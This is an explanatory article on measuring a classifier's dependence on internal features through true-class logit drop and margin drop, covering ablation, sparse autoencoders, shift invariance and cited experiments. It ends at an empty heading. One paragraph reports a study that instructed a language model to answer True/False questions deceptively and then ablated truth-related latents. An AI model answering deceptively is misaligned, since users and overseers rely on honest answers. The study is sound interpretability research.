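# True-class logit drop and classification margin drop as measures of a classifier's dependence on an internal feature

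## What does it mean to measure a classifier's dependence on an internal feature?

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. True-class logit drop and classification margin drop measure how much a trained classifier relies on some part of its internal computation. To calculate either one, a researcher removes that part, runs the model, and records how much the output changes. True-class logit drop is the decrease in the correct class's raw score, or logit, and classification margin drop is the decrease in that score's lead over the highest-scoring other class. Most of these experiments belong to mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a network's internal mechanisms relate to its behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

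### From input to predicted class

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a convolutional network called ConvNeXt-Tiny to sort photographs of aircraft into 70 families. It classifies 92.2% of test images correctly. A photograph enters the network as pixel values, and each layer computes new numbers, called activations, from the numbers it receives. The last feature stage outputs a 7×7 grid with 768 activations at each position. The network then averages the grid over its 49 positions into one vector of 768 numbers, and the final layers turn that vector into 70 scores, one per family.

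These raw scores are the logits. The logit of class c for input x is f_c(x), and it can be any real number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p_c(x) = exp(f_c(x)) / Σ_k exp(f_k(x))

The predicted class is the one with the highest logit. It also has the highest probability, because the exponential preserves order. Suppose, with invented numbers and only three families, that the photograph shows a Boeing 747:

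| Class | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boeing 747 | 4.0 | 54.60 | 0.844 |
| A330 | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.114 |
| Dash 8 | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.042 |

The classifier predicts Boeing 747, correctly.

### Internal features

Ablation work needs to define an internal feature loosely, as whatever part of the computation the researcher intervenes on, whether or not it turns out to matter. Barez and colleagues define a feature more strictly, as a geometric structure in a model's activation space whose activation both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. That definition assumes too much for a test of dependence, because causal relevance is what is being tested.

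The simplest candidate is a neuron, a single number that a layer computes. In a convolutional network, the natural unit is a channel, the map of numbers a layer produces by applying one rule at every position. The aircraft classifier's last feature stage has 768 channels, each a 7×7 map. In a language model, the unit can be an attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text. It can also be a direction, a fixed weighted combination of many neurons. Directions became popular because single neurons often respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity. Removing such a neuron removes its response to all of those concepts at once, so a researcher can't tell from the change in the output which concept mattered.

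A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to untangle them. It learns to rewrite a layer's activation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Sharma's SAE takes the 768-number vector h at one grid position and encodes it as 8,192 numbers, the latents:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation:

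ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training penalises both the distance between ĥ and h and the average size of the latents. The size penalty pushes most latents to zero on any given input. Sharma then looked at the image patches that activated each latent most. One latent responds mainly to the struts between the wings of biplanes.

To remove a latent, Sharma encodes the activation, sets that one latent to zero, decodes, and passes the result through the averaging step and the final layers. Because the decoder is linear, this only subtracts z_i d_i from the rebuilt activation, where z_i is the latent's value and d_i is its column in W_dec. Sharma did this at a single grid position and also at all 49. Averaging reduces a change at a single position to one forty-ninth of its size.

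Because ĥ never equals h exactly, sending the activation through the SAE alters the output even when every latent is intact. Sharma therefore measures from a reconstruction baseline, the output of a run that goes through the SAE with nothing removed. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, instead subtract z_i d_i from the original activation, which leaves in place whatever the SAE failed to capture.

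### Ablation as a counterfactual test

Ablation measures how the classifier's output for the same input would change if the feature had a different value. The researcher runs the model twice, once normally and once with the feature's value overwritten partway through, so that the later layers compute from the altered activations. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes the intervention as a new value whose effects propagate forward. The weights, the input and everything upstream of the feature are the same in both runs, so any difference in the output comes from the overwritten value. Blurring part of the photograph, which Sharma also tried, does not isolate a feature in this way, because it can change every feature that responds to the blurred region.

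A network cannot run with a blank in it, so "removing" a feature means choosing a replacement value:

- Zero ablation sets the feature to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset.
- Resample ablation sets it to the value it takes on a different input.

Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, use the term "interchange ablation" for replacing a feature's value with its value on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this "noising" when the other input is a corrupted version of the first. The choice of replacement value can change the size of the measured effect. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for most components. For an SAE latent, zero is at least the ordinary inactive state.

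Let s be any number computed from the model's output, x the original run and x_a the run under ablation a. The drop is

Δs = s(x) − s(x_a)

The drop in s is its value before ablation minus its value after, so the drop is negative when ablation raises s. Suppose that zeroing one latent changes the three logits in the example from 4.0, 2.0 and 1.0 to 3.5, 2.2 and 1.0. The drop in the Boeing 747 logit is 0.5 and the drop in the A330 logit is −0.2, and the prediction stays the same. Studies usually report the average drop over many inputs.

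An experiment by Cirillo and colleagues produced a large negative drop in a transformer that classifies sounds from images of their frequency spectrum. They ran the model on a recording of rain but replaced the output of one early module with its output from a run on a recording of a vacuum cleaner. The vacuum cleaner logit rose from 0.002 to 7.753, a drop of −7.751, and the model changed its answer to vacuum cleaner.

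Not every paper subtracts in this order, so anyone comparing numbers across papers has to check the sign first. The same article writes the change as after minus before when it estimates a patch's effect from gradients. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, start from a corrupted run, restore one component, and count recovery as positive.

### Presence, correlation and dependence

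It takes different evidence to show that a feature is present, that it correlates with a class, and that the classifier's output depends on it, though these claims are easy to confuse.

Researchers usually test for presence with a probe, a small separate classifier trained to predict a property from the activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is there. But Barez and colleagues warn that a layer can carry information that no later layer uses, such as leftovers from earlier processing. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between information a system represents and information its computation uses, which they trace to neuroscience. They note that a visual category can be decoded from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those representations predict how people categorise what they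 see.

*Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) reports that a probe identified with 100% accuracy which task a language model had picked up from examples in its prompt, but intervening at a single position in the prompt never transferred the task. Transfer worked once the intervention covered nearly all the positions, so the model was using the information, but it was spread across positions and testing one at a time missed it.

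A feature's correlation with a class also doesn't establish that the classifier depends on it. A channel may respond almost only to photographs of one class while the later layers give it little weight. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) tested how much class-selective channels matter in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, by zeroing progressively more channels, either in random order or starting with the most selective. In the fully trained network, removing the selective channels reduced accuracy less than removing random ones. Because the experiment removed many channels at once and measured overall accuracy, it doesn't show whether a particular selective channel matters for its own class. Hu and colleagues cite work showing that selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's importance, but also some studies in which manipulating an interpretable unit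 changed the model's behaviour. In the aircraft classifier, one latent's 50 strongest activations are all on Boeing 747s, which makes it a good candidate for ablation but doesn't establish that the Boeing 747 logit depends on it.

Measuring a classifier's dependence on an internal feature requires intervening on that feature. Tiwari and colleagues did this with the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they instructed to answer deceptively when judging factual statements True or False. They ranked sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents by how closely they align with a truth probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer is to them. Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both rankings. Ablating latents that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Ablating equally large sets from the probe's list alone flipped 6%, and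 ablating random sets flipped 1%.

Some of that gap comes from the method, because the sensitivity ranking selects latents for their influence on the quantity that decides the answer. The 6% is more informative. The latents most closely aligned with the probe usually did not change the answer, though they had more effect than random ones.

### Language models as classifiers

A language model that writes text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) is also a classifier. Its input is the text so far, and its classes are the tokens in its vocabulary. In the simplest form of the final step, described in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (2024), a matrix with one row per token multiplies the last activation vector to give one logit per token, and softmax turns these logits into probabilities. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation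 Learning* (2026) notes that the loss used to train next-token prediction closely resembles the loss used to train image classifiers. But vocabularies usually contain tens of thousands of tokens, according to *Linguistic Collapse* (2024), compared with 70 classes for the aircraft.

A photograph of a Boeing 747 has one correct class, whereas ordinary text often has several acceptable continuations, and the same context can occur in the training data with different next tokens. Researchers therefore write prompts that have one right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda measure Logit(Mary) − Logit(John) on a prompt in which John and Mary go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to somebody, so the next token should be "Mary". For a prompt about the location of the Eiffel Tower, Zhang and Nanda measure Logit(Paris) − Logit(Rome).

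| Image classifier | Language model |
| --- | --- |
| Image | Text so far |
| Class, e.g. an aircraft family | Token in the vocabulary |
| True-class logit | Correct-token logit |
| Classification margin | Logit difference |

The last row is only an approximate match because a logit difference is a margin against a rival token that the researcher fixes in advance. A margin over the whole vocabulary would instead use the highest-scoring wrong token, which may not be John after the sentence about the milk. Tiwari and colleagues fix both tokens, using Logit(True) − Logit(False) for every statement, so the sign of their measure shows which answer the model gives, not whether that answer is correct.

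### The output measure is a separate choice

The researcher has to choose what to measure after an ablation. The second forward pass produces a full set of logits, and s can be the correct class's logit, its margin, its probability, or whether the prediction changed. Barez and colleagues express the general effect of an intervention using a metric M, which they specify separately from the replacement activations.

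Zhang and Nanda compared two metrics, probability and logit difference, using the same model, prompts and patches. On prompts of the John and Mary type, they patched each attention head of GPT-2 small, an early language model, in turn and flagged the heads whose effect lay two standard deviations from the mean. Of two heads known to push against the correct answer, they flagged one when they measured the effect by probability and both when they measured it by logit difference.

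Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing many metrics, since each takes little compute compared with the forward pass it relies on. This applies to the two drops as well, because once a researcher has the logits from both passes for the true-class logit drop, they can compute the margin drop without running the model again. They only need to find the highest competing logit in each pass and do some subtraction.

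## How are the two drops defined and calculated?

Both drops start from the same two lists of logits, one from the normal run on input x and one from the run under ablation, x_a. If y is the correct class, the true-class logit drop is

Δf_y = f_y(x) − f_y(x_a)

The classification margin drop also needs the strongest competing logit in each run:

r(x) = max over c≠y of f_c(x)

The class with this logit is the rival class. *Margin-Based Regularization and Selective Sampling in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), which uses margins to train networks rather than to study ablations, calls it the "competitive class". The classification margin is the correct class's lead over it, and the margin drop is the amount of that lead the ablation removes:

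m(x) = f_y(x) − r(x)

Δm = m(x) − m(x_a)

The margin is positive when the classifier is right, negative when it is wrong, and zero when the top two classes tie.

### The procedure

For one image:

1. Run the classifier and save every logit. If the ablated run will go through an SAE, use the reconstruction baseline here instead.
2. Read off f_y(x), then search the other classes for the highest logit, r(x).
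3. Run the same image again with the feature's value replaced, and save every logit.
4. Read off f_y(x_a) and search the other classes again for r(x_a). The rival may now be a different class.
5. Subtract the second true-class logit from the first to get Δf_y, and the second margin from the first to get Δm.

For a dataset, each drop is the average of its values over all the images. The rival has to be found separately for each image. Averaging the logits over all the images first and then picking the highest competing average gives a different number, because the rival may be an A330 in one photograph and a Dash 8 in the next.

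The average also depends on which images go into it. Sharma ablated each aircraft latent only on the 50 image patches that activated it most, so those averages measure the latent's effect where it is unusually strong. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, drew 100 ImageNet images at random. For each image, they zeroed the groups of neurons that their method had linked to the image's visual concepts. In ResNet-50, the average logit fell from 17.17 to 6.41, but only to 15.66 when they zeroed the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

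### How the two drops are related

Writing out the margin drop and regrouping the terms gives

Δm = [f_y(x) − r(x)] − [f_y(x_a) − r(x_a)]
= [f_y(x) − f_y(x_a)] − [r(x) − r(x_a)]
= Δf_y − Δr

where Δr = r(x) − r(x_a) is the fall in the rival's logit. The margin drop is therefore larger than the logit drop exactly when Δr is negative, meaning that the highest competing logit is higher after the ablation than before. If the highest competing logit falls, the margin drop is the smaller of the two. If every logit falls by the same amount, the margin drop is zero, and so is the change in every probability (shift invariance).

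Take an invented classifier with four classes, where A is correct, and two different ablations of the same input:

| | A | B | C | D | Margin | Δf_y | Δr | Δm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before ablation | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 3 | | | |
| First ablation | 6.5 | 5.5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| Second ablation | 7 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

In the first ablation, A's logit falls by 1.5 and B's rises by 0.5, so the margin shrinks by 2. The second ablation produces the same margin drop, but here B's logit falls while C's rises from 3 to 6 and replaces B's as the highest competing logit. Δr is still negative because it compares the highest competing logit in each run, whichever class it belongs to.

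The identity also holds for averages, since the average of a difference is the difference of the averages. A reader can therefore calculate the average change in the rival logit from a paper that reports only the two average drops. When Sharma removed a latent at all 49 grid positions, the average true-class logit drop over the eight latents studied was 0.098 and the average margin drop was 0.113. Subtracting gives an average Δr of −0.015, so the strongest competing logit rose slightly on average. Readers can't do this with the averages from Kwon and colleagues, because one class's logits aren't enough to calculate a margin drop.

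### Fixed or free rival

The definition of Δm lets the rival change between the two runs, which makes it a free rival. The alternative is to pick one competing class b and keep it for both runs. The fixed-rival drop is then

Δm_b = [f_y(x) − f_b(x)] − [f_y(x_a) − f_b(x_a)]

In the second ablation above, the margin drop is zero if the rival is fixed as B, because A leads B by 3 both before and after. The free-rival drop is 2, because C now trails A by only 1.

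If b is the strongest competitor in the normal run, the free-rival drop can never be smaller than the fixed-rival drop. To prove this, subtract one from the other. Since f_b(x) = r(x), everything from the normal run cancels, and so does f_y(x_a), which leaves

Δm − Δm_b = r(x_a) − f_b(x_a)

r(x_a) is the maximum over all the competing classes after ablation. Class b is one of them, so the difference can't be negative. It is zero when b is still the strongest competitor (or ties for it), and otherwise it equals the distance by which some other class has overtaken b. In the example that is 6 − 4 = 2.

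The proof relies on choosing b from the normal run. For an arbitrary b, let g be the gap between the strongest competitor and b, so that g(x) = r(x) − f_b(x). Then

Δm − Δm_b = g(x_a) − g(x)

Both gaps are at least zero, so the difference can have either sign. If the rival is fixed as C in the second ablation, A's lead over it falls from 5 to 1. This drop of 4 is twice the drop of 2 measured when the rival can change between runs. A similar mismatch can arise in language-model studies that fix a wrong answer by hand, such as Rome for a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. If Rome is not the wrong answer with the highest logit in the normal run, the logit-difference drop may be larger or smaller than the margin drop.

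With a fixed rival b, the margin drop measures how much the feature contributes to the classifier's preference for y over b. The fixed-rival margin f_y − f_b is also easier to analyse, because it is a smooth function of the activations wherever the logits are, while the free-rival margin has a kink where one rival overtakes another. With a free rival, the margin drop measures how much closer the ablation brings the classifier to any mistake.

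### A feature that feeds a linear output layer

Near the end of a network, a researcher can calculate both drops from the weights. Suppose the last layer computes each logit as f_c = w_c·h + b_c, where h is the activation vector, w_c is the weight vector for class c and b_c is a constant. Suppose also that the feature contributes z d to h, with activation z and direction d. Ablation to zero replaces h with h − z d. The constants cancel, and so does the rest of h:

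Δf_c = z w_c·d for every class c

In particular,

Δf_y = z w_y·d

and for a fixed rival c,

Δm = z (w_y − w_c)·d

If the ablation sets the feature to its mean instead of zero, z becomes the difference between the feature's value and that mean.

The first four-class ablation fits this formula with z = 2 and with w_c·d equal to 0.75 for A, −0.25 for B, and 0 for C and D. The second fits z = 2 with 0.5, 0.5, −1.5 and 0. In the second, the feature raises the logits of A and B equally, so it affects the margin only by lowering C's logit. The second ablation also shows that a free-rival drop need not grow in proportion to z, even when the output layer is linear. Removing half the feature gives logits of 7.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0, and the margin is still 3. The entire drop occurs as the second half is removed, because C's logit then exceeds B's.

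*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) uses the same product to map what each concept contributes to a prediction. Each concept has two directions. One measures how strongly the concept is present at each position in the image, which gives z. The other is the direction along which the network encodes the concept, which serves as d. The method multiplies z by the match between d and the class's weight vector.

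The formula is exact by design in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, 2026). CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with the names of the candidate classes. The paper's method describes the image and each class name as lists of concept activations. To score a class, it multiplies the image's activation by the class's activation for each concept, then adds up the products. Deleting one concept therefore lowers each class's score by exactly that concept's product.

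The difference w_y − w_c explains why a feature can matter a lot for a class but very little for a choice between two classes. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, divided each concept's effect on the margin in an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 into its support for the target class's logit and its suppression of the competing class's logit. These correspond to Δf_y and −Δf_c in the fixed-rival version of the identity. They computed both parts by adding up gradients as the concepts go from absent to their actual strength, which gives the same answer as ablation if only a linear layer follows.

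The model often confuses beagles with English foxhounds, and several concepts strongly raised both logits, which cancelled much of their effect on the margin between the two breeds. One concept drawn from the beagle images favoured the foxhound overall. The model confuses beagles with Rhodesian ridgebacks less often, and more of the concepts raised the beagle logit while barely raising the ridgeback logit.

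### Pooling and normalization

Many image classifiers average the feature map over all its positions just before the output layer. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) used this arrangement to trace a class score back to regions of the image, because the score is then a weighted sum over positions as well as over channels. With P positions and activation z_p at position p, removing the feature everywhere gives

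Δf_y = (1/P) Σ_p z_p w_y·d

so the average activation replaces z. Removing it at a single position gives only (z_p/P) w_y·d.

Sharma found an average logit drop of 0.098 when an aircraft latent was removed at all 49 positions and 0.007 when it was removed only at its most active position. The ratio is about 14, though rounding the smaller drop to 0.007 makes it imprecise. A latent that was equally active everywhere would give a ratio of 49. A lower ratio is expected if latents are strong in part of the grid and weak or inactive elsewhere.

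Normalization causes more trouble for the formula. The standard ConvNeXt applies layer normalization between the averaging and the linear layer, as PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.convnext* shows. Layer normalization rescales the activation vector according to how spread out its values are. Removing one feature changes the spread, which changes the scale of everything else in the vector, and the product z w_y·d doesn't account for that change. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes the usual result in language models, where an ablation shrinks the activation and normalization then amplifies the components that remain.

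The error can be large. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compared a linear estimate of each attention head's direct effect on the logits with the effect measured by subtracting the head's output just before the final normalization. In a language model with the usual normalization, the estimates were off by an average of 49% of the true effect. In a version retrained to work without normalization, the error was zero, as expected from the algebra. Δf_y and Δm are defined using the logits from two complete runs, so this error matters only when a researcher skips the second run and calculates the drops from the weights.

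### Predicting margin changes from deeper layers

Puhan and Priya (2026), in *Understanding the Effect of Visual Attention in CNNs*, tested how far a linear calculation still works when more layers follow the feature. In these networks, "attention" means a module that multiplies each value in a feature map by a weight, strengthening some values and weakening others. If F is the feature map and W the weights, the module changes F by

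δF = (W − 1) ⊙ F

where ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry. To measure the module's effect, they ran the network with and without it and compared the margins. They kept the rival fixed, as the strongest incorrect class in the run without the module.

Their prediction takes the gradient of the margin with respect to F, which shows how fast the margin changes as each entry changes, and multiplies it by δF:

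predicted ΔM = (gradient of the margin)·δF

For a linear output layer, the gradient is w_y − w_c, so this formula reduces to the earlier one. It is also exact when the later layers are linear apart from ReLUs and no ReLU switches on or off between the two runs, because a ReLU is linear on either side of zero. If any ReLU switches, the prediction is an approximation.

They tried two kinds of attention module, SimAM and CBAM, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. In five networks with a module in every block, they switched off only the last one. The correlation between predicted and actual margin changes was between 0.90 and 1.00, and the prediction had the right sign for more than 90% of test images in every network. They then trained versions of ResNet-18 with a single module at the end of one of its four stages:

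| Stage with the module | SimAM: correlation | SimAM: mean error | CBAM: correlation | CBAM: mean error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (earliest) | −0.16 | 21.67 | −0.04 | 11.16 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 7.45 | 0.68 | 14.39 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 5.32 |
| 4 (latest) | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The errors are in logits. The prediction is nearly perfect at the last stage but useless at the first. SimAM switched about 36% of the later ReLUs per image at the first stage, compared with 8% at the last. For CBAM at the second stage, the prediction had the right sign for almost 99% of images but missed the size of the change by 14 logits on average. For features early in a network, there is no good substitute for running the ablation and reading the logits.

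Puhan and Priya define the change as the margin with attention minus the margin without it. If removing the attention module counts as the ablation, this change is a margin drop with the usual sign (before minus after). But they chose the rival in the ablated run, the one without attention, so g(x_a) is zero in the formula for an arbitrary rival. This reverses the inequality from the earlier proof, so a free-rival drop would never be larger than the drop they report.

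### Misclassified inputs and the originally predicted class

When the classifier gets an input wrong, the rival is the class it predicted and the margin is negative. The formulas don't change, but a positive Δm now means that the ablation made the mistake worse, and a negative Δm means that the ablation moved the classifier towards the correct answer.

Kwon and colleagues looked at a photograph of a schipperke, a small black dog, that ResNet-50 labelled as a soccer ball. When they zeroed a group of neurons that respond to soccer-ball-like images, the schipperke logit rose, so the true-class logit drop was negative. The margin drop can also be negative in such a case. Suppose, for example, that the schipperke logit rose from 4 to 4.5 and the soccer ball logit fell from 6 to 3.5. The margin would rise from −2 to 1, so the margin drop, Δm, would be −3.

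Some studies track the originally predicted class instead of the correct one, though the two are the same for correctly classified inputs. In the invented soccer ball case, the same ablation gives a logit drop of 2.5 for the predicted class and −0.5 for the true class. The first value measures the feature's support for the model's original answer, and the second measures its support for the correct answer. Tracking the predicted class also works on images without labels.

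Sharma blurred the patches that activate each latent and recorded the probabilities of the true class and the originally predicted class. The average drops in the two probabilities matched to three decimal places for six of the eight latents. They differed for the other two (0.051 against 0.040, and 0.035 against 0.032), which can happen only if the classifier had misclassified some of those images before blurring. A dataset average that includes many such images mixes support for right answers with support for wrong ones, and the two can partly cancel.

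### Two classes

With two classes, there is only one possible rival class, so the free and fixed versions of the margin drop are the same. The margin is the difference between the two logits, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities because the softmax denominator cancels.

Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, used this quantity to study a small transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles that come out of collisions in a particle accelerator. The model decides whether a jet came from a top quark or from lighter quarks and gluons, a background that physicists label QCD. Their measure is

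LD = log p_top − log p_QCD = f_top − f_QCD

LD equals the classification margin for a top jet and the negative of the margin for a QCD jet, where QCD is the correct class. Averaging LD over a mixture of top and QCD jets therefore doesn't give the average margin.

Their zero-ablation experiment avoids the problem by using only top jets. They set one attention head's output to zero at a time and subtracted the ablated LD from the normal one, averaging over 5,000 jets and five separately trained models. The results are ordinary margin drops. The two largest drops among the 16 heads were 1.49 and 1.47, while zeroing another head raised the margin by 0.11.

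The same paper's path-patching scores come from a separate experiment and have a different sign convention. Rai and Ganguly copied a head's output from a normal run into a run on a corrupted jet, then divided the resulting change in LD by the normal run's LD minus the corrupted run's. The corruption had slightly raised the average LD, from 0.021 to 0.089, so the denominator was −0.068. If the score is a ratio of averages, the largest score, +4.25, represents a decrease in LD of about 0.29. The small denominator also inflates the scores, so their sizes are not comparable with the zero-ablation drops.

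## What can a fall in the true-class logit show, and what can it not?

If zeroing a feature lowers the true-class logit by 2, the feature was raising the correct class's raw score by 2. But it may not have helped the classifier choose that class, because the competing logits may have fallen by 2 as well. Researchers still report the raw logit, partly because it avoids some problems that probabilities have.

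### Advantages of the raw logit

The probability p_y saturates as it approaches 1. Its derivative with respect to its own logit is p_y(1 − p_y), which is 0.25 when p_y is 0.5 but about 0.001 when p_y is 0.999. Removing a feature that a very confident classifier uses can therefore leave the probability almost unchanged. In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) generally prefer probabilities, but they accept that, because of this saturation, methods prone to vanishing gradients may do better with logits.

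Suppose a two-class classifier gives the correct class a logit of 6 and the other class a logit of 0, and two features each contribute 3 to the correct logit:

| | True-class logit | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing removed | 6 | 0.998 |
| One feature removed | 3 | 0.953 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0.500 |

Each removal lowers the logit by 3, but the first lowers the probability by 0.045 and the second by 0.453.

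The example also shows that logit drops can add up across features, which probability drops generally don't. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, and the model computes the logits from that total. *The Hydra Effect* uses this to split a token's logit into one contribution per layer. If o_l is the output of component l, w_y is the output weight vector for token y (with the constants of the final normalization folded in), and σ is the number that the final normalization divides by, then

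f_y = Σ_l (o_l·w_y) / σ

The contributions add up exactly if σ keeps its value from the normal run. A real ablation changes σ and the outputs of later layers, so drops measured from complete runs add up only roughly.

The true-class logit drop also doesn't depend on which competitor is strongest. In the second of the two four-class ablations, removing each half of the feature lowered A's logit by 0.5, but the whole margin drop came from removing the second half. A researcher who wants to know how much a feature contributes to class A's score may well prefer the true-class logit drop.

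### Shift invariance

The main objection to the raw logit is that part of it has no effect on the classifier's output. Add the same number t to every logit, and the probability of class c becomes

exp(f_c + t) / Σ_k exp(f_k + t) = e^t exp(f_c) / (e^t Σ_k exp(f_k)) = exp(f_c) / Σ_k exp(f_k)

The factor e^t cancels, so every probability stays the same. The shift t can differ between inputs, as long as it is the same for all classes.

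Now take the four-class classifier again and suppose that a third ablation lowers every logit by 2:

| Class | Logit before | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (correct) | 8 | 6 | 0.946 | 0.946 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| D | 0 | −2 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

The true-class logit drop is 2. The first two ablations had smaller drops, 1.5 and 1, but they reduced A's probability to about 0.71 and 0.70. Ranking the three by Δf_y would put the one that changed nothing at the top. (The margin drop is zero, as it is for any shared shift.)

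With a linear output layer, this happens when the feature's direction d has the same product w_c·d with every class's weight vector. Lerma and Lucas describe the equivalent problem for gradients. If one activation raises every logit at rate K₁ and another raises every logit at rate K₂, neither affects the probabilities, yet the one with the larger K looks more important when measured by its effect on the logits. They add that two training runs could produce classifiers that behave the same around a given input but whose logit gradients give opposite rankings of the two activations.

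A true-class logit drop of zero is also inconclusive. If an ablation changes the logits from 8, 5, 3 and 0 to 8, 9, 3 and 0, the classifier switches from A to B although A's logit hasn't moved. Lerma and Lucas show what is missing by working out how the training loss, −log p_y, responds to each logit. For small changes,

change in loss ≈ Σ_c (p_c − t_c) × (change in f_c)

where t_c is now the target for class c, 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. In the example, the multipliers are −0.054 for A, 0.047 for B, 0.006 for C and 0.0003 for D. The true-class logit supplies only the first of these four terms. The multipliers sum to zero, which is why an equal change in all the logits has no effect on the loss.

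### Are single logits meaningless?

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, use shift invariance to make a general criticism of methods that rely on one class's logit. Adding the same function g(x) of the input to every logit of a classifier leaves its probabilities and loss unchanged on every input, but it changes the gradient of each logit by the gradient of g, which could be anything. They conclude that individual logits are "meaningless on their own".

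They also explain what a change in a logit does measure. It is possible to read a classifier's logits as a model of how likely each combination of image and class is:

p(x, c) = exp(f_c(x)) / Z

Here Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Dividing by the sum over classes cancels Z and gives back the usual softmax, so this reading is consistent with the classifier's output. If all classes are equally common, the change in a logit between an image x and an altered image x′ is a log density ratio:

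f_c(x′) − f_c(x) = log [p(x′ | c) / p(x | c)]

On this reading, a fall of 2 means that the altered image is about 7.4 times less likely as an example of class c, since e² ≈ 7.4. But adding g(x) to every logit changes this density model without changing the classifier. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore object to a common test of explanation methods, in which researchers delete pixels and record the fall in the logit. They argue that this test measures the sensitivity of the implicit density model and recommend recording the change in probability or accuracy instead.

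When a researcher alters the image, the network stays the same, so Z cancels and the logit drop equals the log density ratio. Ablating a feature changes the function that computes the logits, and generally its Z too, so the logit drop equals the log density ratio plus an unknown constant. Shift invariance applies unchanged to ablation, so the advice about probability and accuracy still holds.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the classifier's output. Lerma and Lucas describe one view in which the logits are the real output and softmax is a convenient way to display them, and another in which the probabilities are the real output and the logits are an intermediate step. They favour the second view because training compares the probabilities with the targets and sets no targets for the logits themselves.

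### A classifier altered to have a shared shift

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, built a network in which the problem is severe. They started with VGG19, a convolutional image classifier trained on ImageNet, and added one extra connection. It sums the activations in the top-left position of the last pooling layer over all channels, multiplies the sum by K, and adds the result to every logit:

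t = K Σ_k A_00k, with K = 10

They then applied Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to draw a heatmap of the image regions that contribute to a class score. On a photograph with a soccer ball, the original network's heatmap highlighted the ball. The altered network's heatmap highlighted the top-left corner when they used logits and was unchanged when they used probabilities. The heatmap also highlighted the corner for the class "maze" in the same photograph, and again in a photograph of a dog.

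The experiment used gradients, but the formula implies that zeroing a corner activation of 0.5 would lower every logit by an extra 5. Measured by true-class logit drop, that activation could appear to be one of the most important in the network, even though the extra connection doesn't affect any prediction.

More training wouldn't fix the altered network. The multipliers p_c − t_c sum to zero, so the loss has zero gradient with respect to t, and no gradient reaches the new connection. Lerma and Lucas suggest that something similar could arise by accident, since the original and altered networks have the same loss, but their experiment shows only that such a network can exist.

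### Shared shifts in ordinary classifiers

There is some evidence that shared shifts occur without anyone building them in. In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a generator to reconstruct images from an ImageNet classifier's logits, then added a constant to all the logits and looked at how the reconstruction changed. For a ResNet-152 trained to resist adversarial examples (images altered slightly to cause mistakes), constants between −0.30 and 0.30 mainly changed the reconstruction's contrast and sharpness. The effect was much weaker for a normally trained ResNet-152.

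Teterwak and colleagues checked this directly by changing the brightness of real images and finding the constant that best mapped the new logits back to the old ones. The constant rose steadily with brightness in the adversarially trained network, but rose and then fell in the normal one. It also increased with sharpness in both networks, but much more in the adversarially trained one. They point out that there is "no training pressure" for any such relationship, so they attribute it to a bias in the training procedure.

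They didn't ablate any features. Still, a feature that responds to brightness or sharpness could plausibly move all the logits together, and its true-class logit drop would then include some of this shared movement. This is less of a concern for the normal network than for the adversarially trained one.

### Why raw logits often work anyway

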